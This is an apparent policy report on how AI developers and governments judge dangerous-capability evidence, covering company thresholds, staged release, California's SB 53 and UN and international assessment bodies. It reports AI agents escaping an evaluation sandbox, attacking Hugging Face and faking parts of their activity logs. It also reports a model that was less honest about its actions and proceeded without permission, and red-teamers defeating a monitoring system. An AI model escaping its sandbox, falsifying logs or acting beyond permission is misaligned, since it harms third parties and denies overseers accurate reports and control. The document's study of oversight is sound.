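Like OpenAI, Anthropic judged the evidence itself when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its evidence was stronger. The model had already found thousands of software flaws, so the company did not have to infer a dangerous ability from test answers. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

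Anthropic's written thresholds do not seem to have required this restriction. They cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic was evidently willing to hold back a model without having committed to do so, but a less cautious developer with the same thresholds could have released Mythos to everyone without breaking its promises.

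OpenAI had a threshold that matched the danger from GPT-6 Astra. Its Critical level for cybersecurity covers models that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment.

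OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later it began giving a limited set of organisations access to Astra, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. The evidence for the rating included the test described earlier, in which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Outsiders took part in testing, but OpenAI assigned the rating and decided that its safeguards were good enough. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group can use the model's full abilities in that field.

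OpenAI's first warning came about four weeks before the first customers got access, which was too little time for a study like the biology trial. Stages that last only days may also be too short to show whether attackers can learn to get around the filters. The restriction on who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities was more lasting, and it can protect the public as long as the filters work and nobody steals the weights.

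### Can developers set their own thresholds?

In each of these cases, the company that stood to profit from the release also decided what the evidence meant. Such a company has reason to set its thresholds high and to loosen them when a model approaches them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* applies the criticism to the whole industry. It lists triggers people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its users or pretends to share their aims. The essay argues that models have since met or nearly met all of these triggers, and that companies have not paused.

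One reply is that early thresholds were bound to be poor. People in 2020 had little idea what deception by a language model would look like, and a false statement in a contrived test may not deserve the same response as a sustained effort to deceive. Karnofsky described the first commitments as experiments that might look misguided after a year or two, and expected companies to improve them. Companies would also be reluctant to adopt thresholds if they could never revise bad ones.

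The timing of a revision can help outsiders judge it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later it dropped its pledge to pause. A sceptic would expect this timing, but it does not refute Anthropic's argument about competitors, whose merits do not depend on when it was made. Karnofsky had anticipated that argument in 2024, when he suggested that voluntary commitments could include escape clauses for cases in which a less careful rival was about to take the lead. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge before it believed that such a case had arisen.

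Companies sometimes hold back a model they could have sold. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A threshold for dangerous capabilities might have missed both faults. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as fairly ordinary, because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were also an excellent product.

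Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic plans to commission a roughly yearly review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. It requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information important for judging the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release. Karnofsky himself thought voluntary promises would not keep companies from racing towards large profits. He expected commitments to succeed only with qualified auditors and, eventually, regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves.

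### Internal use and open weights

Staging a public release does not constrain a model already in use inside the company. The incidents of summer 2026 involved models in tests, before any customer could have reported a problem. Automated AI research would also begin inside the company, and might speed up progress for months before outsiders saw the resulting models.

Companies have responded by adding stages before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI thinks frontier training should be done without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses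 significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed.

These measures extend staging to the period that matters most for loss of control, but the public still depends on the company to notice the danger. Anthropic's 30-day period starts when the company makes its determination, so the model may already have been in use for some time. The first step in Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier is to give an outside evaluator permanent access, which could shorten that delay.

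After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer add a release stage or reverse one. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusal training, and later techniques may draw out abilities that nobody found before release. The developer therefore has to judge an open-weight model as though users had already removed its safeguards, and leave a larger safety margin than for a model it can withdraw.

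Developers can still run a small-scale trial before publishing a model's weights. They could first offer the model as a service on their own computers, then publish the weights only if few problems appeared. OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 was similar. This approach works for accidental harms but is less informative about misuse, because attackers who face monitoring and filters will behave differently from those who can run the model in private.

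Karnofsky suggests that developers might promise not to publish the weights of any model that reaches the weapons tripwire. He calls it an open question whether such a promise is always right, since open models bring large benefits and some risks may justify stricter safeguards but not a ban on open release. The answer also depends on whether a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model.

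### An outside gatekeeper

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a separate body to set the tests. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that the companies would pay for the body, and that it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

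Industry leaders Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted independent testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a proposal based on the same template. Fortune (2026) adds that the SEC would have overseen the new body, because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations.

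The federal plan then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology publication The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. By late September the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

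The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises. A shared definition would make it harder for one company to loosen its thresholds unnoticed and, at least among members, would weaken the argument that caution only helps rivals.

But the plan lacks much of what gives FINRA its power. Most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC can overturn its decisions. An AI company could presumably refuse to join the new authority, or leave if a ruling was expensive. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products' safety,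 according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Smaller competitors worry about the opposite, that the three companies could write standards that suit themselves and keep others out. Government oversight would partly answer both objections, but only if officials had the expertise to challenge the companies. People in the industry doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests frontier models, has enough money or technical skill. If it does not, a public regulator would also have to rely heavily on the developers' own evidence to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

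## The case for laws that produce evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence that would show whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, no matter who sets the threshold. Evidence-seeking laws would make more of that evidence public. They appeal to people who disagree about most other AI regulation, because a legislature can adopt them without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

### Rules about process

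Casper and colleagues argue that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. Their argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule but not a process rule, because the government needs the process rule to learn more.

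Mistakes also do less harm under process rules. Many proposals apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which critics rightly call a poor proxy for danger. Banning models above that threshold would keep harmless ones off the market, while requiring companies to register them would only make some companies fill in forms needlessly. A government can therefore accept many more false alarms from a process rule than from a ban.

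Requiring every developer to keep records would also weaken their incentive to avoid documenting dangers for fear of lawsuits, because leaving dangers out would no longer be the safe choice.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors were more cautious, arguing in 2024 that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues complained that the milestones in that article were too vague for anyone to tell when governments had reached them, and that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. In July 2025 Bommasani and many of the same co-authors argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in the journal Science, that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance through testing before release, more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups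 still seem to differ on when substantive rules are justified, but they now agree on much of what governments could do first.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the idea to California. Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts for the report after vetoing SB 1047, and it recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, developers might disclose their internal safety findings, and the state could set up a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines.

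### Fifteen goals and who had met them

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for evidence-seeking regulation. In February 2025, they checked which of these goals Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had met. The table groups the goals by how they produce evidence.

| Mechanism | Goal | Fully in place by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A national AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US |
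| Documentation | Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea |
| Documentation | Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea |
| Documentation | Basic facts about each model; plans to reduce risks; security measures | EU |
| Documentation | Records of computing power used; shutdown procedures | None |
| Outside access | Independent risk assessments; publication of records; comparison of developers' records in court | None |
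| Evidence from use | Monitoring after release; incident reports | EU |
| Evidence from use | Labels on AI-generated content | China |
| Protection of insiders | Whistleblower protection | China, EU |

The EU had fully met nine of the goals and partly met five. China and South Korea had each fully met three, while Canada, the UK and the US had only set up their institutes. Brazil had met none, although a bill that had passed its Senate would have fully met three and partly met three.

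No jurisdiction had fully met any of the goals that would let outsiders check what developers say about themselves. One of these goals is independent assessment, which Casper and colleagues take to include protection for independent researchers. They want developers to document any "safe harbor" policy, a promise not to punish people who test a model in good faith.

The scores should be read with caution because they rate laws as written rather than in practice, and the EU's requirements for general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025. They also weight every goal equally, although an independent assessment probably reveals much more than a registration form.

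### How each tool changes the timing

Incident reporting shortens the time between an event and public knowledge of it. In May 2026, AI agents hijacked a German website, but reporters did not tie OpenAI to the incident until September, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it. If that rule had covered the German case and OpenAI had noticed it at the time, the state would have known by mid-June.

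A shared registry can also reveal a pattern sooner than any one company could. Suppose that each of five companies has a certain kind of failure once a year on average, and that people recognise a pattern after three cases. A single company would take three years on average to see three cases, while a registry that received reports from all five would have three after about seven months.

Outside testing provides evidence before a model is released, or even before staff use it widely, when problems are easier for the developer to fix. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning, which outsiders seldom see.

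Whistleblower protection lets insiders disclose what they already know, so it could produce evidence within days and without new research. Documentation is mostly useful later. Someone investigating an accident in 2028 may need to know what the developer had tested in 2026, and nobody can reconstruct those records afterwards.

### California's first year

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion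 in damage. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* adds that they must follow the framework, and must publish the results of their risk assessments before releasing a new model.

The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of these reports without naming the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, forbids the office to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade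 secrets or cybersecurity.

The incident rule failed its first prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the exclusion of safety evaluations as one reason the attack fell outside the law. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

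California found out more through an ordinary investigation. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it has been transparent and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. If the numbers are right, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the incidents it disclosed when investigators asked.

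OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That wording would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

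*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a direct answer to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and uses what it learns to write better rules later. The study calls the law a critical first step but says California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and needs more people who can evaluate models. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. They have useful knowledge of how the law works, but several now work for organisations with a stake in it.

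Outsiders cannot easily judge what SB 53 has produced so far. Companies publish their frameworks and model reports, but incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to the state in confidence. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

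New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers.

Illinois goes further on verification by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits of their compliance from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the law, SB 315, as the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An analysis by California State Assembly staff shows that an earlier draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits, with time for the young auditing industry to grow, but the final law left them out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement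 therefore depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The EU has the strongest powers to demand evidence. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which include the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Commission can also request documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

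However, the Act may share part of California's gap. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an attack by an unreleased model during a test. The reports are also mostly confidential, so outsiders will have trouble judging how well the system works.

### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

National AI institutes give governments their own technical staff, but most institutes depend on developers' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release under voluntary agreements, and neither has a legal right to demand access to a model. Several bills in the US Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before deployment, but none has become law, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Governments and companies also draw on the same small pool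 of experts. METR, for example, works with the UK institute, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and assesses the major American developers.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit some to Anthropic, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with such access could see a model during training and find problems that a few weeks of testing before release would miss.

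Anthropic has largely put the idea into practice. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may then tell readers that it removed something and whether it agreed. Six people can still examine only part of what a large developer does, as one security specialist complained in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

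Other evaluators have less independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays for the work and which was already its commercial partner. People familiar with the talks said that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

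OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
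- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of the company's own behaviour tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to some employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Limited scope also left gaps in an earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. The two groups agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and they covered only 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

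Access is less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. SB 53 might not protect someone in that position. It covers employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators.

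### Disclosure without a duty to act

A company can disclose a danger and carry on. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report suggests a reason for doubt. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. The public learned from the review something it could not have learned from the company alone, but Anthropic was free to disregard it.

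Casper and colleagues reply that records change behaviour when outsiders can use them. If a court could compare developers' precautions, each developer would have a reason to keep up with its rivals. No jurisdiction had given its courts that power, but SB 53 has a similar but weaker effect because it holds companies to their published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. Without a published framework, the group would have had nothing to compare the release with, and without the law, breaking it would have mattered much less.

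The same rule may encourage companies to promise less. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't forbid weakening the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A law of this kind could make the company explain the change but could not hold it to the pledge. To stop companies from weakening their frameworks, legislators would have to set minimum standards, which would be substantive regulation.

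### Incidents that nobody notices

Companies can report only what they detect. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Poor detection also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose one developer has 30 incidents and catches 80% of them, while another has 90 and catches 20%. The first will report 24 and the second 18, so the more dangerous company will look safer. In the earlier example of five developers, if each noticed only a third of its failures, the registry would need almost two years instead of seven months to collect three cases.

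Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their models, as OpenAI has proposed, and by accepting reports from victims as well as developers. They can also have someone test the monitoring. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. A regulator that knew roughly what share of incidents a company misses could interpret that company's reports much better.

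### Studying the problem indefinitely

Some opponents think even evidence-seeking laws require too much. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 would make developers spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. Casper and colleagues answer that the large developers had already promised to do much of what such laws require. Some people who usually distrust regulation also support these laws. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 is better than a system in which the state approves each model, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast.

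Such broad support could also be a warning sign, since people who never want substantive rules can still vote for another study. Casper and colleagues share this worry, which is why they objected to vague milestones. A study helps with a decision only if some possible result would change it. For example, a legislature might be willing to restrict a model only if it thought the chance of serious harm was above 30%. If it now thinks the chance is 10%, a study that could raise that estimate to 20% at most won't affect the decision, however good the research is.

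Lawmakers can guard against this by writing down in advance which findings would lead to which rules, and what will happen if there is no clear finding by a certain date. This would apply if-then commitments to the government itself. SB 53 contains no such trigger. An analysis by California State Assembly staff explains that the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on which developers the law should cover. But the law does not require legislators to respond to what the incident reports show.

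## International bodies that assess the evidence

California can enforce SB 53 because frontier developers do business there and the state has investigators and courts. Most governments have no frontier developer they can enforce rules against. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The United States and China thus produced 88% of the total, and private firms made about nine in ten of the models. A health ministry outside those two countries can test whether a public chatbot gives safe advice in the local language, if it has the staff, but it can rarely make the developer hand over records.

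International agreement also tends to take longer than national law, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI. Its members took office almost 17 months later, in February 2026, and they can only write reports. At the doubling rates the panel cites, the software tasks AI can complete became between 5 and 18 times as long over that period.

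### Who assesses the evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest of the current assessments. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, independent researchers write it, and a secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute supports them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They summarise research and do not recommend policies. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The writers now also publish shorter "key updates" between editions to keep up with new models. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards.

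The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a formal mandate from governments. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The first members were chosen from over 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. AP reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments.

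The Panel must publish one summary report a year, which may be "policy-relevant" but not prescriptive, and it can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its July 2026 report was preliminary, and the first full one is due in 2027. The Panel is not allowed to cover military AI, and it takes this to exclude even chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. Governments have made little progress on military AI elsewhere. Only 35 of the 85 countries at one summit signed a declaration on it, and the United States and China did not, according to *Mỹ, Trung Quốc không ký tuyên bố chung* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

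National AI institutes test models, which neither of these bodies does. Since 2024 some of the institutes have worked together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Governments run the institutes, and the network has no regular reporting cycle like the Panel's. Its members compare methods and run joint tests so that results from different institutes can be compared. For their first joint exercise they chose Llama 3.1 405B, which any institute could run without asking for access because Meta had published its weights.

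### Geneva, and a channel between Washington and Beijing

The Panel presents its reports to governments at an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Over 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

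The governments did not negotiate any commitments. Under the resolution, the Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, in this case the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence". Few governments would object to the first two listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits.

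Most governments had come to Geneva mainly for access to AI rather than evidence about its dangers. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, found the same pattern in delegations' statements, where access to the technology was the recurring theme. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The paper found very little in the statements about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

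That priority is reasonable for a country with hardly any AI industry, and capacity also matters for safety, since a government without engineers can't check anyone's claims. But it means most states may not press for testing or limits even when the Panel reports a serious risk. The AI summits have moved in a similar direction. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, China and India agreed to work together on risks from frontier models. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which 88 countries and organisations endorsed, emphasises access, growth and "industry-led voluntary measures", according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026).

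The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could produce somewhat more. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities. They were already planning those consultations in November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The United States and China, which build most frontier models, have also started talking directly. In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. It is hard to tell how much the channel has achieved, partly because officials would probably use it in private. It could be valuable if an AI agent from one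 country accidentally broke into systems in the other and officials had only hours to find out whether it was an attack. The channel would do little for the other 191 members of the United Nations unless the two governments shared what they learned.

### Is the UN Panel independent?

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the Panel's first report, argues that the Panel has not shown that it is independent of industry or governments. The researchers work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. They point out that the Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave or on what conditions, and that it published no declarations of its members'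 interests. The Panel also did not explain how it chose its topics, and they ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They say explicitly that none of this is evidence of capture.

The UN's documents address part of the criticism. Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments filter what the Panel writes, but the preliminary report states that the Panel had full discretion over its content. In September, the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) added that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Panel members have also promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

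Industry influence is harder to dismiss. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it has no rules on publishing them or on when a member should stand aside. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed rules of procedure and settled for a vague text. They had also been unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, but that office now coordinates it. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the secretariat, pooled funding, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. These requests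 seem modest, given that the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database.

They also object that the Panel warns about developers who assess their own products, yet relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence for its claims about what AI can do. One of their examples, the doubling time for software tasks, comes from METR, which is not a developer but needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The objection is stronger for safety tests, which mostly come from the companies. The Panel could say more about where each figure comes from and how far it trusts it. But it could not replace the companies' evidence even if it were more independent, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and no government has given it the right to demand records.

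Their complaint about disagreement matters most for the evidence dilemma. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and members need not endorse every point. Suppose 30 of the 40 members put the chance of some disaster at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%. The Panel could truthfully write that most experts consider the risk very low, although the average estimate is almost 6%. A government that would act at 5% needs to know about the minority. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, adds that questions such as how a country should attract investment in computing are political, however the Panel describes its mandate. Showing where members disagree would also help readers distinguish scientific findings from political judgements.

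### What the climate panel does differently

The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. It too reviews existing research and avoids prescribing policy. Governments help decide which questions it examines, comment on its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Each round of reports takes six or seven years. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every seven months, it would increase more than a thousandfold in six years, so an AI assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

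The UN's AI Panel is much faster. It wrote its preliminary report within four months of its first meeting. In September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it published a brief concluding that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The brief was an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That seems reasonable in exchange for speed, as long as readers know about it. The IPCC was also quick at first, finishing its first assessment in 1990, less than two years after it began. It slowed later, as its reports grew and governments had more at stake in the wording.

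Line-by-line approval can weaken a text. In April 2014 governments removed charts from an IPCC summary that showed emissions by countries' income group, because the grouping might have affected who would have to pay in later negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. But a government that has accepted every sentence can't easily dismiss the findings as foreign or biased afterwards. During the negotiations over the AI Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role for reasons like this, and rich countries firmly opposed it. The Panel can work quickly and freely, but any government that dislikes a finding can ignore it.

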